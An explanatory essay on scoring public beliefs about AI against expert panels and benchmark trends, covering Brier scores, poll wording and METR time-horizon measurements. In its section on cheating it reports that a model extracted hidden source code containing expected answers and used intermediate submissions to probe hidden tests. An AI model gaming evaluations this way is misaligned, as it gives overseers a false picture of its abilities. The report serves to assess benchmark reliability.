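# What to score public beliefs about AI against when experts and trend data disagree

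## What calibration means and which public beliefs can be scored

Public beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) are what people outside the field think about what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, and how they will affect work and life. Commentators use polls of these beliefs to conclude that the public overrates or underrates AI. Any such conclusion needs a standard to score the beliefs against. The best standard is the outcome, meaning whether the predicted event happened. For most of the interesting questions about AI, the outcome is years away, so people who want a verdict sooner use a stand-in, such as the median answer of a group of experts or a trend line through past test results.

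In 2026, the stand-ins for outcomes conflict. Trends on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, suggest very fast progress. Panels of experts tend to expect large changes spread over a decade or more. Surveys of businesses suggest that AI has so far done little for most firms' results. A person who expects AI to change little before 2030 therefore looks badly wrong when scored against the benchmarks and fairly sensible when scored against the business surveys.

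### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is calibrated when her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Under the strict definition in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), she is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability she has used, the event happened on exactly that share of the occasions when she used it. Weather forecasters are the easiest to score because they state a probability every day and the outcome is known by evening.

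In this sense, a single forecast has no calibration. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, that doesn't show she was wrong, because her forecast implied that about three such days in ten would be dry. Measuring her calibration requires many days on which she said 70%, and preferably many on which she said 20% and 90% as well.

No real record matches perfectly, so statisticians measure the mismatch. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, sort the days into bins, one for each forecast the forecaster has used. For each bin, they square the gap between the forecast and the actual frequency of rain. The calibration score is the average of these squares, weighted by the number of days in each bin, and a score of zero means perfect calibration.

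Calibration alone is too weak a test of a forecaster, as Foster and Hart show with an old example. Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first predicts which days will be wet.

| | Day 1 (rain) | Day 2 (dry) | Day 3 (rain) | Day 4 (dry) | Calibration score | Brier score |
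|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating forecaster | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Fifty-fifty forecaster | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. It rains on half the days when the fifty-fifty forecaster says 50%, but only the alternating forecaster's predictions help you decide when to take an umbrella.

They differ in the last column, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many forecasts. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who was certain and right every time scores 0, and someone who was certain and wrong every time scores 1. The fifty-fifty forecaster gets (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 on wet days and (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25 on dry ones, so her average is 0.25 whatever the weather.

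Foster and Hart write the Brier score as the exact sum of a calibration score and a term they call refinement, which measures how mixed the outcomes are inside each bin. The alternating forecaster has one bin of wet days and one of dry days, so the refinement term is zero. The fifty-fifty forecaster has a single bin that holds both, and her whole score of 0.25 is refinement. A third forecaster sees the pattern but is timid about it, and says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. He is miscalibrated, because it always rains on his 75% days, but his Brier score is 0.0625, a quarter of the fifty-fifty forecaster's. A test of calibration alone would rank her above him, even though he has learned something about the weather and she has not.

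Someone who answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question about AI's future will be calibrated if roughly half of the events happen, but their answers won't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

Calibration is also easy to fake. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 proof by Foster and Vohra that someone who knows no meteorology can follow a procedure that produces calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does. Haghtalab and Qiao's group describe a simpler way to cheat. Outcomes come in blocks of three: a coin flip, then a certain 0, then a certain 1. An honest forecaster who knows this says 50%, 0%, 100%. Her 50% bin holds only coin flips, which seldom split exactly in half, so she is usually slightly miscalibrated. A dishonest forecaster also says 50% on the flip. If it comes up 1, he says 50% again on the next step, though he knows the outcome will be 0. If it comes up 0, he waits and says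 50% on the last step, though he knows the outcome will be 1. Each block then puts exactly one hit and one miss in his 50% bin, so his calibration is perfect.

The trick gives him a worse Brier score, where lower is better. Over a block, the honest forecaster scores 0.25, all of it from the coin flip, while the cheat scores 0.25 on the flip and another 0.25 on the step where he pretended not to know the outcome. This holds generally because the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability that is actually correct given what has happened so far.

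One weakness of the Brier score is that it depends on how predictable the events are as well as on the forecaster's skill. Even the best forecaster scores 0.25 on a fair coin, so two people's scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions. The strategy with the best expected score may also not be the one most likely to win a contest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens when the answers to different questions are correlated. In 2023, someone forecasting US politics in 2025 could pick a winner of the presidential election and answer every other question as though that person had won. This strategy fails badly half the time and beats every careful forecaster the other half.

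Questions about AI are correlated in this way, since many of them depend on whether the present pace continues. A person who bets everything on "fast", or on "it's a bubble", has a fair chance of looking like an excellent forecaster for a few years. Paleka and Goel's group write about AI systems that make forecasts, but the procedure they recommend also applies to people. It is to ask about events that have not happened yet, wait until the questions resolve, and then score the answers. They note that this can take months or years.

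### Scoring a belief before the outcome is in

Suppose we want to score beliefs about an AI milestone before we know whether it will happen. A panel of experts gives it a 60% chance of happening by 2035, and a member of the public gives it 20%. If we assume that 60% is right, we can calculate how much worse the member of the public should expect to score than the panel.

Write p for the right probability and q for the person's. With probability p the event happens, and the person scores (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the person scores q². The expected Brier score is therefore

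p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which multiplies out to p − 2pq + q². Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The p(1 − p) part is in everyone's expected score, even that of someone who knows the right probability, because the event itself is uncertain. The (p − q)² part is the excess loss, the amount added by believing q when p is correct. If p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, someone who gives the right probability expects to score 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Someone who says 20% expects 0.24 + 0.4² = 0.40, so their excess loss is 0.16.

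These are averages over the possible outcomes, but the person will get only one actual score. If the milestone arrives, the person at 20% gets 0.64 and the panel gets 0.16. If it doesn't, the person gets 0.04 and the panel gets 0.36. Even if the panel's 60% is exactly right, the person gets the better score four times in ten, so a single milestone is weak evidence of who had the better belief.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has ever observed p. The panel's 60% is an opinion, and it occupies the place in the formula where the right probability should go. Suppose the right probability is something else. Then the person and the panel both have an excess loss:

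| If the right probability is | Excess loss of the person (20%) | Excess loss of the panel (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Even if the panel is somewhat wrong, scoring against it can still correctly show who did worse. The person does worse than the panel if the right probability is above 40%, the halfway point between the two beliefs, and better if it is below. The size of the gap changes much more easily than its direction. It is 0.16 if the panel is exactly right, 0.08 if the right probability is 50%, and 0.32 if it is 80%.

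A stand-in for the truth, such as an expert panel, can only show that a belief is wrong if the two are far enough apart. If the panel might be off by 20 points in either direction, we can safely score a belief as wrong when it is more than 40 points from the panel's estimate, but not when it is 15 points away. With that margin of error, a headline reporting that the public is a few points more sceptical than the experts doesn't show that the public is wrong.

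Disagreement among an expert panel's members is one clue to how far off the panel might be. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects forecasts about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question was how likely AI is to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation review that language models drafted and RAND researchers checked, reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%. If 81% is right, an expert at 30% has an excess loss of about 0.26, well above the 0.16 of the supposedly ignorant member of the public in the example above. The panel's median may still be a good estimate, since errors in opposite directions can cancel, but that has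 to be argued for, and the formula simply assumes it.

It also assumes that p and q refer to the same event. A panel that gives 60% to "an AI system will pass the medical licensing exam" has not given a p for "AI will replace most doctors". And p has to be a probability. A trend line gives a level of performance at a date, and turning that into a probability requires an assumption about how far actual performance tends to deviate from the line.

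### What pollsters actually collect

All of this requires a q, meaning a stated probability for an event with a deadline. Poll questions about AI seldom ask for one, because pollsters have other purposes. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the 80,000 Hours podcast that one reason to survey people about a new technology is to track change over time, as surveys once did with the spread of the internet. A vague question is good enough for that if its wording stays the same.

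Some survey answers about AI are claims about what it can do now, and some are forecasts. A great many are preferences about what AI companies or governments should do. Others compare AI with what people have said about it, without naming those people. Only the claims about the present and the forecasts are true or false as they stand, and the forecasts often need revising before anyone can score them.

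A claim about the present, such as "AI systems can write a working computer program from a description in plain English", is true or false on the day somebody answers, and a tester can check it that same day. Polls contain fewer such items than one might expect, but some come close. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives*, which covers a survey of 1,004 registered voters from late February and early March 2026, reports that 60% feel confident they can tell whether something is AI-generated. That is a claim about one's own skill, so a tester could measure calibration by showing each person a hundred pictures, asking how confident they are in each answer as a percentage, and checking how often the 90% answers are correct. Fox's pollsters did not do this, so the 60% measures only confidence, and we don't know how accurate those voters are. In the same survey, 47% called AI very or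 somewhat useful in their day-to-day lives, and 53% said it was not very useful or not useful at all. Respondents are the authority on that question, so a benchmark result cannot show that their answers are wrong.

Claims about the present go out of date quickly, so a fair scorer has to use the facts as they stood when people were polled. Sarma and Bhatt's team count four leading laboratories that released major new models within 25 days in November and December 2025, each of which briefly took the top places on capability benchmarks. A poll conducted during those weeks could have recorded an answer that was correct when given but wrong by the time the results were published.

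#### Forecasts without probabilities

The richest set of forecasts comes from Pew, which in 2024 put the same questions to the US public and to AI experts. Pew asked, among other things, whether AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, overall and in particular occupations. These are the shares who said fewer, according to Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*:

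| AI will lead to fewer jobs… | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| overall | 64% | 39% |
| for teachers | 43% | 31% |
| for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| for lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| for cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| for journalists | 59% | 60% |

If expert opinion is the benchmark, the public overestimates AI's effect on jobs overall and on teachers, underestimates it for truck drivers and lawyers, and is about right on cashiers and journalists. The table as a whole doesn't support a single verdict on whether the public overrates AI, though a writer could reach one by citing only one row.

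A worse problem is that these percentages, including the 64%, are shares of respondents, not probabilities. Someone who thinks a fall in jobs is slightly more likely than not says "fewer", and so does someone who is certain of it. In the worked example, where the right probability is 60%, the same answer could mean an excess loss of zero if the respondent's probability is 60%, or (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it is 100%. The second is the same as the excess loss of the person at 20%.

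The comparison also does not account for people who said they did not know. On truck drivers, 21% of the public was unsure, which partly explains why so few said "fewer". Being unsure is not an error, and on some of these questions it may be the best answer available.

Pew came a little closer to probabilities elsewhere in the survey, where it asked how likely various things were. There, 74% of the experts and 17% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make humans more productive over the next 20 years, the largest gap in the forecasting part of the survey. These answers at least place respondents somewhere on a scale, but "very likely" can mean 75% to one person and 95% to another. Pew also didn't specify how much more productive people would have to be, or compared with what.

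Even for jobs, the outcome will be hard to interpret. In 2044 government statisticians will be able to count truck drivers, but to tell whether AI led to any change in that number, somebody will have to estimate how many there would have been without AI, and economists will disagree about that estimate. The LEAP question about the Millennium Prize Problems is far better suited to scoring. Each panellist gives a number, the deadline is 2040, and judges only have to decide whether a proof is correct and whether an AI system found it. If that happens before then, the question resolves early.

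Pollsters can still measure changes in belief by repeating a question. Pew asked about jobs again in June 2026, and 71% of 3,488 US adults expected fewer over two decades, up from 64% in 2024, as reported in The Indian Express' *AI optimism fades among youth, new research reveals* (2026). Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Respondents may interpret "fewer" differently, but their interpretations probably haven't changed much in two years, so the rise is likely to be real. The two surveys cannot show whether it brought the public closer to the truth.

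Comparisons between pollsters are less reliable. Semafor reports a 2026 survey by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly eight in ten US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, a larger share than Pew found for a period twice as long. The difference probably comes from wording and sampling. GovAI's review *What does the public think about AI* warns that results depend heavily on question framing, sampling methods and timing. A difference of a few points between two pollsters' results is therefore poor evidence that beliefs have changed.

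Some forecasts are too vague to be made scorable. In the Fox News poll, 53% of voters said that AI will change the way we live "a lot" in the next few years, up from 43% in 2023. In 2030, two people could agree on every fact about the country and still disagree over whether life had changed a lot.

#### Preferences

In September 2026 the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing "too fast", while 27% called the pace "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. These answers can't be scored against a benchmark trend, because "too fast" means faster than the respondent would like, or faster than is safe, and a measurement of speed doesn't show what people would like.

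The reporters' interviews illustrate how a person's forecast of AI's speed can differ from their feelings about it. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old in Albuquerque, expected AI to keep progressing fast on its own and added that the speed "doesn't really bother me". Someone else may think that AI is improving slowly and that even this is too fast for schools to handle. An optimist and a sceptic about AI's abilities can therefore give the same answer to the AP-NORC question, and two people with the same forecast can give different ones.

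Pew Research Center had asked nearly the same question in February 2026. Its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for "too quickly", 19% for "at about the right pace", 2% for "too slowly" and 16% not sure. The AP-NORC figures add up to 99%, so they include almost no unsure respondents. Some people who would have told Pew they were unsure may well have answered "about right" or "too slow" in the AP-NORC survey.

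A lot of recent polling measures preferences or worry, which can't be scored for calibration. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that nearly three-quarters of US adults want slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds support an immediate pause until somebody proves it safe. The survey also asked what AI can do now and when more advanced systems will arrive, and those answers can be scored. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it, and that most of them worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Worry depends on both how likely people think a harm is and how bad they think it would be, so someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3% can consistently be very worried.

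Survey answers that look like forecasts sometimes express preferences. Pew asked whether AI would have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, and 56% of experts but only 17% of the public said that it would. Part of that gap is disagreement about what will happen, and part is disagreement about what counts as good, on which machine learning experts have no special authority. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected a positive impact, and technical knowledge seems unlikely to explain a difference that large. Pew also found that 63% of the public thinks AI will never get to a point where they would trust it with important decisions. This is partly a forecast of the respondents' own future feelings, and because it says "never", events could disprove it but not confirm it.

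#### "Overhyped"

Sellers (2026) reports in *96% of Americans says they've tried AI; 51% say it's overhyped* that 51% of Americans call AI overhyped. "Overhyped" means that AI falls short of what others have claimed for it, so the statement is neither true nor false until we know which claims are meant. Some leaders of AI laboratories have predicted artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do, within one to four years. Other people claim that chatbots are useful for drafting letters. AI could easily fall short of the laboratory leaders' predictions while exceeding the claim about letters.

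One of the AI experts Pew interviewed, unprompted, judged AI separately as a general intelligence and as a productivity tool. The expert said that we do not yet have an artificial general intelligence comparable to human intelligence and that "the hype shouldn't be that", but called AI "a very good product" for raising productivity. A single yes-or-no question about whether AI is overhyped would have missed this difference.

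In a March 2026 poll, Talker Research (2026) asked 2,000 US adults a gentler version of the question, whether AI had lived up to the capabilities they had been told about. Scripps News reported that 48% said partially, 30% completely, 17% not yet and 6% never. This wording is somewhat better than "overhyped" because "partially" and "not yet" allow answers other than a flat yes or no. But the poll doesn't show what each respondent had been told or by whom, and people who read the technology press are judging AI against different promises than people who hear about it from relatives.

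Quinnipiac University instead asked respondents to compare the speed of AI's development with their own earlier expectations. According to *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 51% said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as expected and 8% not as fast. So in the same year, 51% of Americans in one poll called AI overhyped and 51% in another said that it had exceeded their expectations. A person who expected little of AI but heard others promise much more could honestly say both. In principle the Quinnipiac answers can be true or false, since each respondent once expected something. But nobody recorded those expectations, and people's memories of them are weak evidence.

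All of these answers can be scored once someone specifies the claim. "AI is overhyped" could become "there is less than a 10% chance that AI will do most economically valuable work by 2030", which is an ordinary forecast with a probability and a date. "Most" and "valuable" would still need definitions, as terms in any forecasting question do.

### Capability, deployment, economic effect

A repaired question also has to specify what sort of change it is about. Sarma and Bhatt's team separate three stages, which are worth adopting with slightly plainer names. Capability means that an AI system can do a task. Deployment means that people use it for the task at scale. Economic effect means that this use shows up in output, jobs or prices. Their final stage also includes national security and the balance of power between states.

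The gaps between the stages can be long. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software can spread faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but that figure measures deployment and doesn't show whether anyone produces more.

Truck driving shows how easily a poll question about one stage can be mistaken for a question about another. Whether a computer can steer a truck down a highway is a question of capability. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who spoke to the AP, imagined self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night, which is deployment. He feared losing his job, which is an economic effect. Pew's question about truck drivers concerned only jobs. A respondent might be sure that computers can already drive trucks and still expect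 no fewer drivers in 20 years because of regulators, insurers or unions. That person would be among the 67% who did not say "fewer", and a careless reader would conclude that he underrates the technology.

The stages differ in how well anyone can check them. Government statistics cover jobs and output, though slowly and with revisions, and surveys cover use. People can check the capability of released systems by trying them, but Sarma and Bhatt's group defines capability by the first time a system with the ability exists, and they think this will probably happen inside the company that built it. They also doubt that controlled tests can always establish the broad abilities that matter most. So someone who says "AI cannot do that yet" can be right about every product on sale but wrong about a system that nobody outside one company has seen. A fair scorer should judge people's beliefs against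 the systems they could have tried.

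## The case for benchmark trends

Capability is the only one of the three stages that outsiders can test for themselves, and people who score beliefs against benchmark trends build their case on that. Nobody can inspect how a member of an expert panel arrived at her opinion, whereas another tester can check a benchmark score by running the same model on the same problems. Scores have also risen steadily for years, so extrapolating them gives a prediction for next year that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. On this view, someone who believes that AI has stalled is wrong about a measured quantity, and if a poll shows that many people believe this, it has measured a public error.

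Single benchmarks make poor trend lines because they saturate, meaning that models reach scores near the maximum. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models learn to do very well on a test almost as soon as it appears, somebody writes a harder one, and scores on the two tests aren't comparable. Sarma and colleagues estimate that a leading benchmark is often useful for less than two years. Measuring a long-run trend therefore requires a common scale for very easy and very hard tests.

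METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, proposed human working time as a scale for measuring AI capabilities. Its measure, the time horizon, is now the main evidence for the benchmark view. The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart of it while AI companies compete for the top score.

### How METR measures a time horizon

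Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a financial simulation run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

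The researchers then paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks without human times, the length is based on researchers' estimates.

Next, each AI model tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. Models pass short tasks more often than long ones, so the researchers fitted a falling S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each model's results. If t is the length of the task, the curve gives

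chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h and β are numbers chosen to fit that model's record as closely as possible. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the 50% horizon of the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours and their 80% horizon at about an hour and a half. Those horizons imply a β of about 2/3. The resulting curve predicts that these models will pass about 95% of ten-minute tasks and about 20% of 96-hour tasks, but METR could not check the 96-hour prediction because it had no tasks longer than 30 hours at the time.

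Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works unattended for 12 hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so the model does not have an even chance on every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

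### From horizons to doubling times

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon grows by the same multiple every year, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The end points alone give nearly the same answer. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a rise of about 3,300 times, or nearly 12 doublings in a little over six years, which is about 193 days per doubling.

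METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, enlarged the set of tasks to 228 and re-measured 14 models. It gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, measured about 12 hours. The update also gives three doubling times, which differ in how far back the trend line starts. The last two columns below extend each line from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, counting a working month as 167 hours.

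| Line fitted to models since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon one year later | Time to reach a working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 43 hours | 25 months |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 83 hours | 16 months |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 209 hours | 11 months |

Later estimates of the doubling time cluster near the middle row. Poleg, using METR's results file, reports about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over the whole period. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives four months for METR's plot, which is close to Poleg's figure since 2023.

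The fastest trend line is nearly five times as high as the slowest after one year and 23 times as high after two. At that point, models would handle a month's work on the slowest line and nearly two years' work on the fastest.

Suppose a member of the public gives a 20% chance that some model will have a horizon of 80 hours (two working weeks) within a year of Opus 4.6. The trend line that starts in 2024 makes this close to certain, the 2023 line makes it about even, and the 2019 line makes it unlikely. If we turn those into probabilities of 95%, 50% and 10%, the person's excess loss is 0.56, 0.09 or 0.01, so the same belief is badly wrong or very nearly right depending on the year the line starts.

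Even the slowest of the three trends multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, so someone who is sure that models will be no better at these tasks a year from now disagrees with all of them. The trends are a much better standard for judging whether someone is right about the direction of progress than about its speed.

The starting point is also uncertain. Understanding AI noted in April 2026 that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a wider spread than the gap between the slowest and fastest lines after a year. Kwa and colleagues partly answer this by noting that errors are correlated across models. If the sample contains easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, so the estimated growth rate is more reliable than any single model's horizon. This does little for a projection, which also needs a starting point.

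### Epoch AI's smoother line

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses a statistical model to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142.3 for o1 in December 2024 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra gives 167.

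Epoch's estimates of the yearly rate are similar as long as the trend line begins in 2024 or later. With data up to December 2025, Epoch put the rate at about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before April 2024. With data up to September 2026, it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points. Extending the 15-point line from GPT-5 would have given an expected best score of about 166 when Astra arrived.

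Epoch's index is steady, but its points have no meaning outside the index. Few people have a view on whether AI will gain 14 points next year, and ten points at the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as ten points at the bottom. METR's time horizons are noisy, but a layperson can understand them. People who favor benchmark trends tend to use Epoch's index to argue that progress is regular and METR's horizons to explain what that progress means in practice.

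The two lines are also less independent than they look. Both rely mainly on tests with answers a computer can check, and developers have made their largest recent gains by training models on that kind of problem. Both lines show faster progress since about 2024, which may reflect a general speed-up or one confined to problems of this kind.

### Can the scores be trusted?

#### Harnesses

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has scored both 99.9% and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that a system has to figure out by acting in them. The same model was run with two different harnesses, the software that passes the model its task, gives it tools and manages what it remembers. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the higher score came with a "Provider Adapter" harness that rival developers can't use, and the lower one with the benchmark's neutral Standard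 harness.

Holding the harness fixed makes scores comparable over time, so the Standard figure is the one to use for a trend. It is still far above the half a percent that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported for the best model when it launched the test in March 2026. The 99.9% is probably more relevant to a claim about the present, because one fair run with good supporting software is enough to refute the claim that AI can't solve such puzzles.

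METR ran into a milder version of the problem when it changed its harness. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 122 minutes with the old harness and 164 with the new one, while GPT-4o's fell from about nine minutes to six. On the new tasks, each of the three models METR compared had almost the same horizon with both harnesses.

#### Faulty test sets

A benchmark's answers can also be wrong. People had cited Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, as a gauge of mathematical ability. In June 2026, Epoch published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected version of the hardest group of problems, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

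Correcting the benchmark's errors makes little difference to the trend. The best Tier 4 score was about 5% on the original problems in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected ones in September 2026, as QbitAI reported. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right because the answer key was wrong, the early score should have been about 9% instead of 5%, which is too small a change to turn the rise into a plateau.

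SWE-bench Verified is a worse case. It tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, and for years AI developers quoted their scores on it in nearly every model announcement. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of 138 of its problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Epoch now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

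Seeing the problems in advance raises scores, while bad tests lower them. About a sixth of the problems have bad tests, so a model that wrote only correct code could still lose about a sixth of the marks. A flat trend near the top of the scale may therefore reflect the bad tests more than the models' ability.

The fault also affects doubling times. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, they got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspected that the benchmark's makers had underestimated how long the easy problems take people, which would make early models look weaker and the trend line steeper. So one of the fastest trend lines on record came from a test that the field has since largely rejected. Defenders of benchmark trends can fairly reply that testers were able to find these errors because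 the problems and scores were open to inspection, and that nobody can audit an expert's intuition in the same way.

#### Cheating

Models sometimes pass a task without doing it. In its June 2026 summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR reported the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had evaluated with its usual harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were checking.

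A model's score depends on how the scorer treats runs in which it cheated. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. It scores 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if those runs are excluded. METR found that Sol's horizon depended heavily on such choices and on how much cheating the reviewers caught.

The problem is largest on the longest tasks, where there is already the least evidence. Metavert, citing METR's May 2026 risk report, says reviewers judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Older models were caught doing this less often, so the long-run slope should be fairly reliable, but the last few points, where any projection starts, are not.

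#### The top of the scale

In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR needs failures as well as successes to locate the halfway point of the logistic curve. Once a model passes most of the available tasks, the halfway point lies near or beyond the longest of them, and the estimate relies on the curve's formula where there is little data. In a comment that Understanding AI quoted, David Rein of METR insisted that the organisation's warnings about "extremely noisy" measurements are meant literally.

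METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions shows that a model's measured horizon can fall when its performance improves. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people under 15 minutes. Counting all of those failures as passes lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the easy failures had flattened the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Using only the tasks whose contents METR has kept private cuts the figure to just over 7 hours. Fixing a mistake in the fitting procedure had already lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

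The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. The March note finds that only about 80% of METR's estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks that look longest are likely to have overestimated lengths, which probably inflates the horizons of the best models.

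METR's author tried a dozen or so reasonable alternatives, and nearly all of them stayed inside the published interval, though most lowered the 50% figure. When a test saturates, people can build a harder one. METR's November 2026 update adds much longer tasks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) describes a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis released the same month, on which the best model scores 12%. But a new test starts a new series, and joining it to the old one takes judgment. When METR enlarged its task set in January, the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although neither model had changed.

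#### Fifty per cent or eighty

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons matters because few employers would keep a worker who failed at half of their tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. For early 2026 it is eight times shorter, at an hour and a half compared with 12 hours.

Those who trust the trend answer that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at about the same rate. In the 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. The choice of success rate therefore affects when a model reaches a given task length, but not whether it does. An eightfold gap is three doublings, so at 131 days each the 80% horizon runs about 13 months behind. Someone who insists on 80% reliability could accept the trend and add about a year to its dates. METR expects a 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate, but this remains a guess. METR doesn't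 publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

### Does the line measure the right thing?

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objected to the vertical axis, calling it a flawed premise to rate a problem's difficulty by how long people take to solve it. Some tasks do break the pattern. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) mentions simple spatial reasoning, which is quick for people and hard for models, and other work that would take a person a long time and a model very little. But the same paper treats the clear trend as a sign that the measure captures something real, and across METR's tasks as a whole, models' average success falls quite regularly as the time people need rises.

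Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), have since made the objection more precise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimates from data how a task's difficulty for a model depends on the time it takes a human. For most lengths the relation is close to METR's assumption, but between about 2 and 30 minutes it is nearly flat, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for a model than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

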